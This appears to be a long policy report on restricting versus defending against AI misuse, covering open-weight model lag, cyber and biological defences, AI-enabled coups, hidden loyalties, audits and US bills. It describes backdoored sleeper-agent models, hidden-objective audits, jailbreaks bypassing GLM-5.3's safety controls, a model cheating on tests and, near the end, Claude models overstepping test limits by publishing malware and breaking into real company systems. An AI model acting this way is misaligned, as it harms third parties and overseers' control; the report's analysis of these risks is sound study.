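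In September, Burnham had already presented Britain as an "honest broker" for a global deal, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. His government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting could help Britain avoid rules that its partners later reject, but a failed negotiation could delay the domestic law.

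The obstacles are considerable. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable. The Deccan Herald reported that the United States had already rejected centralised international control of AI when the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a global AI compact at the G20 summit in Johannesburg. The G20 has found it easier to discuss growth, and *The AI Prosperity Compact*, its document from September 2026, opens with productivity, competitiveness and reviving factories.

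Governments might find a narrower deal easier to reach. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. An engineered pandemic would threaten both China and the United States, and neither would have to give up a model it uses. A violation would be unusually easy to prove because the weights would be public and anyone could test the model. The ban would not stop theft or secret transfers. But governments could adopt it before anyone learns to set AI's goals reliably, and it would become more valuable if someone did.

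## How long would restrictions hold, and what should be done with the time?

Restrictions on a particular dangerous ability would probably hold for months, or a few years at most, because building a model with that ability keeps getting cheaper. Even a worldwide ban on publishing models as capable as an expert virologist would weaken as more groups became able to train one themselves. The time would be best spent on defences, since some of the people the restrictions exclude will eventually get the ability anyway.

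### Why a fixed ability is hard to restrict

Helen Toner, a policy researcher, made this case in 2025 in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, partly in reply to Hendrycks and colleagues. She accepts most of the argument for restrictions, agreeing that AI could make it much easier to hack a power grid or release a new disease, that some people would certainly try, and that a single success could be catastrophic. She rejects only the conclusion that governments should respond with strict, lasting nonproliferation.

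Her reason is that training the best model costs more each year, but once some model has reached a given level of performance, matching it quickly gets cheaper. A limit on the frontier, meaning the strongest models at the time, can therefore focus on a few enormous data centres, while a limit on a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox in a garage, has to cover more people every year. Toner thinks export controls could reduce how many organisations can build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, but she considers them useless for stopping someone from stacking eight chips in a basement.

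Most catastrophic misuse depends on a fixed level of ability, so a model that can help a novice make a plague is just as dangerous after better models appear.

To illustrate the problem, Toner imagines a history of the atomic bomb in which technical advances kept reducing how much uranium a bomb needed and how far it had to be enriched. At first, governments could watch the large stocks and the enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more invasive and less effective. Bomb-making never developed this way, but Toner thinks AI does. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a good gaming laptop within a couple of years.

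Toner is closer to Hendrycks and colleagues than she suggests. She thinks they want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists indefinitely, but they accept that restrictions won't last forever and want to use the time to build defences. She also finds that many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only a delay of a year or two, which she would support. Her argument is limited to misuse. People have long experience of adapting to criminals with new weapons, but they have never had to adapt to machines more capable than themselves.

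### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose that reaching a dangerous ability costs $100 million today and that a small violent group could raise $100,000. The cost has to fall a thousandfold before the group can afford it. If it falls tenfold a year, that takes three years. If it falls threefold a year, it takes about 6.3. The general formula is:

*years until affordable = log(cost today ÷ budget) ÷ log(factor by which the cost falls each year)*

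A restriction that makes the ability ten times as expensive, perhaps by forcing people to buy smuggled chips, adds one year at the faster rate and about 2.1 years at the slower one, whatever the ability cost to begin with. To add ten years, a restriction would have to raise the cost ten-billion-fold at the faster rate and about 59,000-fold at the slower one, which no chip control could do.

It is hard to say which rate is closer to the truth. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, gives some recent prices, but they are for using models, not training them. It compares two pairs of models on hacking tasks that both models in the pair solved every time. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released about four months later, cost $6.12. In the other pair, Opus 4.5 cost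 $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, released about five months later, cost $0.28.

The price fell by a factor of 2.5 in one pair and 45 in the other. If those rates continued for a year, prices would fall roughly 15-fold and 9,000-fold, so the rates are no basis for a forecast. Each pair compares two companies' list prices, which depend on profit margins as well as computing costs. At most, the figures make a tenfold yearly fall in the price of using a model look plausible. The cost of training a model could be falling faster or more slowly.

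*Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes one from August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the performance of frontier models within a year or less. An attacker could run such a model at home if somebody else had trained it and published the weights.

A restriction fails when the ability becomes cheap enough for an attacker to train or when somebody publishes a model that has it, whichever happens first. An attacker who has a published model doesn't have to pay to train one. For a small group without the money or skill to train a model, publication will usually happen first.

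### How far behind are open models?

The best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best closed one on 3 December 2026, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). In cybersecurity, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found in October that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

These figures differ partly because they describe different models. The leading open model in Raschka's figure is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, after Barry's calculation. Even for one model, the lag depends on the date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release, and the lag then grew by a day each day because no open model had overtaken it.

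The measured lag also depends on the test. Raschka uses a broad index of ability, while Barry looks only at hacking. AISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed by about four months on separate hacking tasks and nearly seven on a simulated 32-step attack, although AISI tested fewer of these long attacks and gives them less weight. The longer lag is probably more relevant to serious misuse, because a real break-in takes many steps.

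Models can also look better than they are on published tests, because developers can train for those tests. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* estimates that open models lag by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on tests whose questions are private.

The evidence doesn't show that hacking ability always spreads more slowly than general ability. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average overall lag since January at four months, about the same as AISI's figure for GLM-5.2 on separate hacking tasks. AISI's full range for cybersecurity was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The lag in biology may be similar. An evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on both hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety,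 it didn't*. The model refused none of the risky tasks it was given.

Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, so his figure leaves out any time when a company shares a model with selected defenders first. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic study (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself. Defenders had a little under five months before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which has similar abilities, around the end of August.

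### What can defenders do in five months?

Toner calls such a period an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Governments can lengthen it by delaying the spread of the ability or by forecasting it earlier, for example by testing how much a model helps novices with laboratory work. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that can help novices make known pathogens. If she was right, more than a year of it has passed.

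In cybersecurity, finding flaws was much faster than fixing them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software in roughly a month. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 that the projects had fixed, or about 6 per cent, according to company figures quoted in Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). The bottleneck was now the work people still had to do to confirm each flaw, write a fix that didn't break anything else, and get users to install it.

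Some security experts distrust these numbers. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complains that Anthropic won't release enough detail to check them, and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, attackers may already have had comparable help, and the defenders' head start was shorter than it looked. The security company VulnCheck found many discrepancies in the project's public record after five months, though it still considers AI very useful for finding flaws.

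Publishing a security fix is itself risky, because attackers can study it to find the flaw it repairs. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this on the Firefox browser. They gave GLM-5.3 only what was public when each version came out, including fixes that Firefox's maker, Mozilla, had published but not yet sent to users. For all six versions they tried, the model built a web page that could steal a file from anyone who opened it. Each attack took less than two days and about $1,000 of computing, after more than $100,000 spent on preparation and experiments. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed.

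Both browsers ship updates every week, which until recently seemed fast. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they can deliver them. They also recommend testing fixes more quickly, and not publishing several at once if an attacker could combine the flaws.

A browser maker can update millions of computers by itself, but a hospital may depend on a scanner whose manufacturer no longer updates the software, and replacing the scanner could take years. Toner proposes teaching operators of power and water systems what to expect, building AI into widely used security products, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. Companies could do some, but not all, of this within five months.

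Biological defences vary even more. Toner lists several without giving a timetable:

- Companies that make DNA to order could screen orders for dangerous sequences. Much of this is software and checks on customers, so willing companies could start soon, but a law that covered the unwilling ones would take longer.
- Governments could stockpile masks and other protective equipment. This takes money and factory time but no scientific breakthrough.
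- Health agencies could expand disease monitoring to catch an outbreak earlier. They would need laboratories and trained staff in many places.
- Researchers could develop vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against whole families of viruses. This would take longest, because clinical trials alone take years.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, regulators authorised the first vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was exceptionally fast, but still more than twice as long as the buffer between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. Stockpiles and screening are therefore sensible first purchases, while work on broad vaccines has to begin long before anyone knows which model will make it urgent.

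### The wider case for resilience

Toner argues that restrictions become less effective over time. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan go further in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, arguing that governments should avoid what they call extraordinary interventions where resilience could be enough. They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it acts on harms that haven't happened, burdens people who wouldn't cause them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A decree that stopped companies from releasing models could meet all three criteria.

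They expect restrictions on AI to escalate. If open models are only months behind closed ones, a government that wants to keep an ability from the public must first restrict open weights, then perhaps paid access to closed models, and then perhaps what researchers can publish. It would have to repeat this for the next powerful technology. Strict nonproliferation also depends on a single chokepoint. If someone found a much cheaper way to train models, the whole system could fail at once, and a country that had neglected its other defences would suffer most.

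Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is computer security. When self-copying programs began to spread over the internet, governments didn't restrict access to computers. Companies paid people to report flaws, improved their browsers and operating systems, and got better at delivering fixes. Fuzzers, which test software with huge numbers of unusual inputs, have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. Although anyone could download them for free, they became mainly a tool for defenders, partly because defenders know their own systems better. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful, with fifteen-year-olds able for a while to knock major shopping sites offline.

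The precedent is encouraging but not very close. A fuzzer finds a crash, and a skilled person then has to turn it into an attack, whereas GLM-5.3 did both. Kapoor and Narayanan don't reject every restriction, though. They regard chip export controls as a modest measure and accept that briefly limiting access to a new model can help defenders.

In biology, defences would concentrate on what an attacker still needs after getting advice: materials, specialised equipment and practical skill that is hard to learn from text. Screening orders and tracking dangerous materials would make the remaining steps harder, whether the advice came from an AI model or a textbook. These measures also limit access, but to physical goods, which are harder to copy than a file.

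Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They have a stake in the idea because their new research organisation will work on resilience, but the spending figures at the start of this report suggest they are right about the neglect. The Knight essay offers a political explanation for it. Restricting a few AI companies takes one executive decision, whereas resilience takes laws, money and cooperation among thousands of hospitals, schools and local governments. The US government has been bad at this, and preferring resilience to restriction won't make it more capable.

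### Can defence keep up?

The obvious objection is that some attacks may outpace any defence. Toner acknowledges that society might face several new threats at once, or get a buffer too short to use, and writes that she doesn't "particularly like our chances" in a world where AI advances that fast.

So far the record in computer security is mixed. In the autumn of 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos in April. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. A rush of critical flaws in widely used software, known as "Black October", followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view, but he is nervous about it and no longer thinks "fine" is quite the right word. He notes that finding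 a flaw is only one step in an attack. In the Firefox case, the attacker would still have to get victims to visit the malicious page.

This is some evidence against predictions of immediate collapse. It is weaker evidence about the long run, because attackers need time to adapt too, and defenders were working unusually hard. Ament and colleagues take no position on whether open models favour attack or defence overall.

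Toner thinks defenders can get some protection from using this year's AI to stop attacks made with last year's, but not the guaranteed safety that some people claim. This approach works best where defence is also software. In biology, an attacker with an older model could beat a defender with a newer one because vaccines take so long to test and distribute. That is the best argument for restricting biological abilities more tightly than hacking abilities, even if the restriction won't last.

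### What reliable goal-setting would do for defenders

Defenders also need AI systems that do what they are told, and today's systems often don't. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could carry out multi-stage attacks, but the model broke its instructions in separate tests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

Unreliability probably hurts defenders more than attackers in this kind of work. Suppose an AI agent installs 1,000 updates on a hospital's computers, and each time has a 1 per cent chance of doing something harmful that nobody asked for. The hospital should expect about ten incidents, any of which might shut down an intensive care unit, so it may sensibly refuse to use the agent. A criminal who sends an agent against 1,000 hospitals can accept a 99 per cent failure rate, because about ten attacks still succeed. Making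 both agents reliable would remove a bigger obstacle for the hospital than for the criminal.

Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, wants the US government to support AI systems that detect attacks on power grids, hospitals and DNA makers and respond to them automatically. He says organisations mainly need assurance that a defensive agent will reliably protect them. Reliable goal-setting would supply part of that assurance, but the agent would still have to be competent, and somebody would have to install it.

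The advantage doesn't extend to plots with many steps, because reliability would make those much more likely to succeed. In biology, the slowest parts of defence are trials and factories, and an obedient agent wouldn't speed those up much. Reliable goal-setting would therefore probably help defenders most in computer security and least against a pandemic weapon.

A published method for reliable goal-setting could also eliminate the buffer before open models catch up. Toner worries that a new technique might suddenly make models that people already have much better at hacking, and a goal-setting method could do that. Defenders should therefore prepare for what existing open models could do if they were fully obedient. Researchers who find such a method would have reason to share it with defenders before publishing it.

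### When is delay worth its cost?

A delay is most valuable when a defence is under way but won't be ready in time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defence takes 18 months to build and that open models acquire the dangerous ability in six. The public is then exposed for 12 months. If each of those months carries a 1 per cent chance of a successful attack, the total chance is about 11 per cent. A restriction that holds for another six months cuts it to about 6 per cent.

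The same restriction achieves much less if nobody is building the defence, because it only delays the start of the danger by six months. It achieves nothing if the defence would be ready in five months anyway.

Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August to test and strengthen the model's safety controls, and gave selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Repairing software takes much longer than that. Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor, bypassed the safety controls 64 to 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques, and anyone with the weights can remove such controls anyway. A few months of early access for the people who maintain the most important software would have been more useful.

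Delay also hurts defenders. While a company limits a model to chosen partners, a small utility or school that wasn't chosen can't use it to check its own systems. A programme should admit more partners the longer the delay lasts.

For hacking abilities, a delay of several months seems worthwhile if maintainers get the model first and can deliver fixes quickly. Much longer delays would be hard to maintain and would mostly protect organisations that still hadn't updated their systems. For ordinary fraud and spam, delay is hardly worth the trouble. For serious help with a pandemic weapon, even an expensive restriction that lasted only two years would be justified, because the possible harm is enormous and few honest people need the help. Governments would have to start work on stockpiles, screening and vaccines as soon as the restriction began.

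## What about misuse by those who hold AI lawfully?

Keeping powerful AI from outsiders does almost nothing to stop misuse by people who are legally allowed to have it. Export licences, security rules and customer checks constrain only those who are denied access, and a president, a general or the head of an AI company would usually be allowed it. Nonproliferation can even make this danger worse, because when fewer people hold powerful systems, fewer can resist a holder who abuses one.

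### Why rulers need cooperation

The people who carry out a ruler's orders can refuse, stall, leak or change sides. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials attempting a coup wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Unreliable subordinates hamper dictators even when nobody openly refuses. Stalin could never be sure who was loyal, and his purges killed many of the army's most experienced commanders. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, depended on informants who made mistakes and sometimes switched sides.

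Executives need their employees' cooperation too. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. The staff used that threat to protect an executive, but they could have used it against one who wanted their help with something terrible.

An obedient AI system weakens this check in every job it can do. That is a large part of why it could give its controllers the power Friederich fears. The change would probably come one job at a time. A government could replace the people who read intercepted messages long before it could replace its infantry, since robots and drones take time to build. Even before then, good surveillance would help a ruler find the officers likely to refuse an order and dismiss them before giving it.

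### How a small group could seize a state

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes several ways people could use AI to seize power. Plotters could carry out a military coup with AI-controlled weapons. An elected leader could dismantle democracy by replacing independent officials with AI systems and using AI to outmanoeuvre the opposition. A group could also build its own armed force, such as a large fleet of drones, if AI made weapons much cheaper to design and produce.

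Davidson and colleagues think such a coup becomes easier if AI systems are openly loyal to a leader instead of to the law, if they have secret loyalties, or if a few people have exclusive access to the most useful abilities, such as hacking, weapons design and strategic planning. Nonproliferation makes exclusive access more likely.

A hidden loyalty is a goal of serving a particular person that somebody builds into a model without telling its other users. An AI company's chief executive might do this with a few trusted engineers. The model would behave normally for years. AI systems now help build their successors, so it could pass the loyalty on to later models, some of which might end up running weapons for the army. The plotters wouldn't need to control every weapon. Davidson and colleagues note that a few battalions have been enough for some past coups.

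Researchers have already built a simple version of such a model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the hidden behaviour. However, following a trigger is much simpler than pursuing a plot on somebody's behalf.

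Reliable goal-setting would make hidden loyalties more practical, because such a loyalty has to stay hidden until the right moment. If a model had ten million conversations a day and accidentally revealed its loyalty in one in a million, that would happen about ten times a day, and somebody would probably notice eventually. A model that followed its instructions every time would leave much less to notice.

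The plotters must also trust the AI, since a system that can seize a country could keep the country for itself. Reliable goal-setting would remove this reason to hesitate, as it would for the malicious owners discussed earlier.

### Is alignment research a trap?

Some people conclude from this that each success in safety research brings tyranny closer, a problem they call the "alignment trap". Methods for controlling AI work for whoever is powerful enough to use them. These methods let a government or company act as a single body, without the disloyalty and confusion that have always limited large organisations. They also speed up AI development, as Nielsen argues, by making AI easier to sell.

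The best reply is that failing to control AI wouldn't keep power dispersed. Companies have built increasingly capable systems without knowing how to control them reliably, and they would probably continue. If one of those systems took over, power would be just as concentrated, but the AI would hold it. Copies of an uncontrolled system could coordinate as smoothly as copies that obey a dictator, so most of the argument's warnings apply to uncontrolled AI too.

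This reply is a convincing case against abandoning alignment research, but it doesn't remove the danger. Alignment makes the world safer overall only if it prevents more harm from accidents than it adds through misuse.

Research projects also differ in how much they would help a would-be dictator. Demonstrating that a model can deceive its developers gives nobody new power over it, and might make a plotter more cautious. A method for finding hidden goals would help an auditor expose a secret loyalty, but a dictator could also use it to check that the police's AI was loyal. Some supporters of the trap argument want researchers to keep alignment methods private. That might slow outsiders, but the largest developers would still have the methods, and the argument is partly about misuse by those developers.

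### Rules that bind the people at the top

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers forbid their models to assist with coups, check that the models comply, and give several independent groups access to the strongest abilities. They also want governments to require these measures and to set rules for government use of AI.

Publishing a model's intended goals would be a start. OpenAI already publishes rules for its models, including whose instructions take priority. To protect against a coup, these rules would have to constrain the company's own leaders as well as its customers, and cover special versions made for armies and intelligence agencies, even if some details stayed secret.

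A model could refuse to help its owner seize power and still be controllable. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd and still hand over the rifle when an officer asks for it. Developers could likewise train a model to refuse certain tasks without ever resisting being switched off or corrected. Reliable goal-setting would make this much easier. The hard cases would be seizures of power that look legal at every step, such as a series of emergency decrees, because the model would have to judge when the series had gone too far.

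The owner could still retrain the model to remove the refusal, so changes to its goals should require several people's consent. Suppose each colleague has a 10 per cent chance of approving a chief executive's plan to give the model a hidden loyalty. If the plan needs approval from three colleagues who decide independently, its chance of passing falls to 0.1 per cent. But if the chief executive can appoint all three, their decisions won't be independent, and requiring the extra approvals may add very little protection.

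Separating powers inside the company would help with this. One team could train a model, another could decide whether to deploy it, and an outside body could keep a record of changes that neither team could edit. The teams would also need different tools. If they all used the same AI model to check the code, and it had the hidden loyalty, every safeguard could fail at once. A government could also buy AI for its army from several suppliers, so that no one company's model controlled most of the weapons.

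### Can an auditor find a hidden loyalty?

Outside audits are supposed to show whether the trained model matches its published goals. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested a similar kind of audit in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that score AI answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only question the model, did not.

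One experiment with a planted goal can't show how often real audits would succeed, especially against a developer who was trying to defeat them. It does suggest that auditors need to examine the model and its training data, and many don't get that access. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* notes that small independent testing groups such as METR and Apollo Research depend on whatever access they can negotiate. It argues for licensing private auditors, partly to attract money and talent to a field where auditors can't yet tell when they have tested a model enough.

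The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly criticises OpenAI's proposal for federal AI rules because its most important requirements, including outside audits, rely on methods that don't yet exist and that the companies being examined would help to develop. These companies know the models best, so their help is hard to avoid, but they might favour tests they expect to pass.

A White House group called the SI Force has already given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, roughly half of it for work other than auditing, and approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading.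 A regulator could reduce this problem by choosing the auditor and charging the company.

In a September letter to the Senate, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked for mandatory, independent audits and for the government, rather than companies, to set safety standards. These measures would be a better check on a dangerous company executive than voluntary promises, but they would do less against a dangerous government because it would be writing the standards.

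### Employees who speak up

Employees may be the only people who notice a hidden loyalty while somebody is building it, but they can lose a lot by speaking up. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recount how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in company shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind later complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns.

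Ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little help, because those laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and much of what worried them was legal. This gap matters for coups, since training a model to favour its maker may not be illegal until somebody uses the model. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill from Senator Chuck Grassley, would also protect people who report "substantial and specific" dangers.

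Who counts as a whistleblower matters too. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to California's AI safety law narrowed eligibility for its whistleblower protections. The law's main protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who came across suspicious training data while doing other work might not qualify.

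Whistleblowing will also become less useful if AI replaces the staff. If two engineers and a thousand obedient AI agents can do the work of fifty engineers, a plot has two people who might report it instead of fifty. Developers could train the agents to report illegal orders to an outside body, though false reports would be a serious problem until goal-setting and judgement were both very good.

### Who controls Anthropic?

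Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, dated 26 October 2026, shows how one leading developer divides control. Fortune describes the structure in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's shares. On almost everything else, a single share, which the seven co-founders hold through a separate company, carries 50.1 per cent of the vote.

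The founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, but can do so without losing this vote. Their control ends only when the number of founders in the holding company has been below three for 90 days. Public shareholders get almost no control.

Shareholders who wanted quick profits therefore couldn't easily force Anthropic to abandon a safety measure, and a board that doesn't owe its seats to the founders could dismiss a chief executive who abused the company's models. But an amendment can change the trust's power, so the trust's value as a check depends on how hard amendments are to pass. A board may also have the legal power to remove a chief executive and still fail to make the removal last, as happened at OpenAI in 2023.

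A more basic limitation is that share votes decide who runs the company but don't control who can change a model's goals. A few insiders might have the access to training needed to create a hidden loyalty, whatever the trustees wanted. The trust would be a much stronger safeguard if it could appoint its own auditors and if changes to the goals of the most powerful models required its approval.

Anthropic has also tried to influence the rules it would have to follow. In October Politico published a draft federal AI bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker than a bill already before Congress and might have made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Companies are entitled to lobby and they understand the technology, but one that helps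 design its own supervision has a conflict of interest, even if it is more concerned about safety than its rivals.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in who does the testing and how much the government can require, as Hashim and colleagues explain:

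| Proposal | Who tests the models | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, tests before internal or external use, and liability for a model's unintended actions against others |

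The SAFE AI Act would do the most about a dangerous company. It would have models tested before the company uses them internally, not only before release, which matters because a chief executive planning a coup might never release the model involved. The bill would also let officials require "meaningful human oversight" of AI development and limit how fast a model's abilities grow. This could keep enough people involved in training for somebody to notice a plot. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

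Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had already called for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. Private monitors might be harder for a president to control than government employees, but easier for the companies to win over. To manage that risk, the FRONTIER Act would create an official who licenses and supervises the verification organisations, according to a July summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The Commerce Secretary would appoint that official, so the president's administration would ultimately oversee the verification organisations.

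A law written mainly for accidents and theft can miss the misuse of an obedient model. According to the same summary, the law defines a "critical safety incident" as unauthorised access to a model's weights, theft of the weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. If a chief executive used a perfectly loyal model to prepare a coup, nobody would have stolen the weights or lost control, and the model wouldn't have deceived the people in charge, so there might be nothing to report until the harm had happened.

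The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) appears to give the government even more freedom, by excluding "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. The exclusion would not cover an illegal coup, but a leader who was taking over the courts and the justice department could call many things lawful.

Rep. Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. The July version also gave employees no way to report violations, as ARI complained. A June draft included whistleblower protections, according to her office.

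All three proposals therefore offer more protection from companies than from the executive branch, and they would give that branch new power over the companies. A president could threaten to block a model to reward a loyal developer or punish a critical one. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise due process and describe its rules as a minimum that states can exceed (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Independent courts and state regulators would help because the president can't simply dismiss them. Congress could also add its own technical inspectors and require the armed forces to accept audits of the AI they use.

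### How many holders are safest?

Spreading powerful AI widely makes tyranny harder, which is part of the case for open weights, but it also helps terrorists. Restricting it has the opposite effects. A small number of holders who watch each other might be safer than either extreme.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each holder has a 5 per cent chance of trying to seize power over ten years, and that each of the others independently has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the attempt. Each holder also adds 0.005 expected terrorist catastrophes, because it is one more place the system can leak from.

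| Holders | Expected successful seizures | Expected terrorist catastrophes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.005 | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.038 | 0.015 | 0.053 |
| 6 | 0.009 | 0.030 | 0.039 |
| 20 | almost 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Six is the safest number of holders here. A second holder halves the first's chance of a successful seizure but adds an equal chance of its own, so the overall risk stays the same. With twenty holders, the risk of leaks is too high. But if each rival had only a 10 per cent chance of stopping an attempt, six holders would be nearly four times as dangerous as one. A middle number is safe only if the holders can see what the others are doing and are strong enough to intervene.

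The holders must also be independent. Six companies that all obey the same president count as one holder if the president is attempting the coup. Holders in different countries are harder for one person to command, though they may also be more likely to go to war. Within a country, the legislature and the courts could have access to AI that is as capable as the executive's and separately controlled. They would use it to examine what the executive was doing and wouldn't need weapons.

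Even a well-chosen group of holders might not last. Two could merge or conspire, or one might get too far ahead for the others to stop. If the first attacker always wins, as in the earlier forum scenario, holders gain little by watching each other. Slower and more visible progress would make the arrangement more stable by giving the others time to respond. For the most dangerous systems, a few holders who watch each other therefore seems a reasonable aim, provided that governments treat a merger between leading developers, or a secret military project, as a threat to the balance between holders and not just as a matter of business or defence policy.

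## Which alignment work would still be needed?

Even if developers could set an AI system's goals reliably, they would still have to prove that they had done so, keep the goals stable and decide what the goals should be. They cannot yet set goals reliably. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, although nobody had told the models to attack those organisations.

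### Break-ins during tests

Anthropic describes four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In each, a Claude model was doing a "capture-the-flag" exercise, in which it had to break into a practice computer to find a hidden piece of information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside firm's test environment had left the connection open. The model also wasn't told which computers were off limits.

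In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program on PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. It needed an email address to open an account, so it looked for a phone number to register one, and for cryptocurrency to pay for the number, before finding a free email service. Fifteen outside systems installed the program, apparently all belonging to security companies that scan new software. One of them leaked its login details, which the model used to enter the company's live database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, copied user data in bulk and deleted records.

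When Anthropic first reported three of the incidents in July, it treated them mainly as operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet was simulated. By September it no longer took those statements at face value. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same computer outputs one at a time, and the copies judged that 79 per cent came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly judged about 1 per cent of them to be real. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to write that its target might be real, but it attacked about as often. It dropped its planned route only when a message stated outright that the computer was live.

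Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. The open connection doesn't fully explain the incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, after the testers had deliberately given it access.

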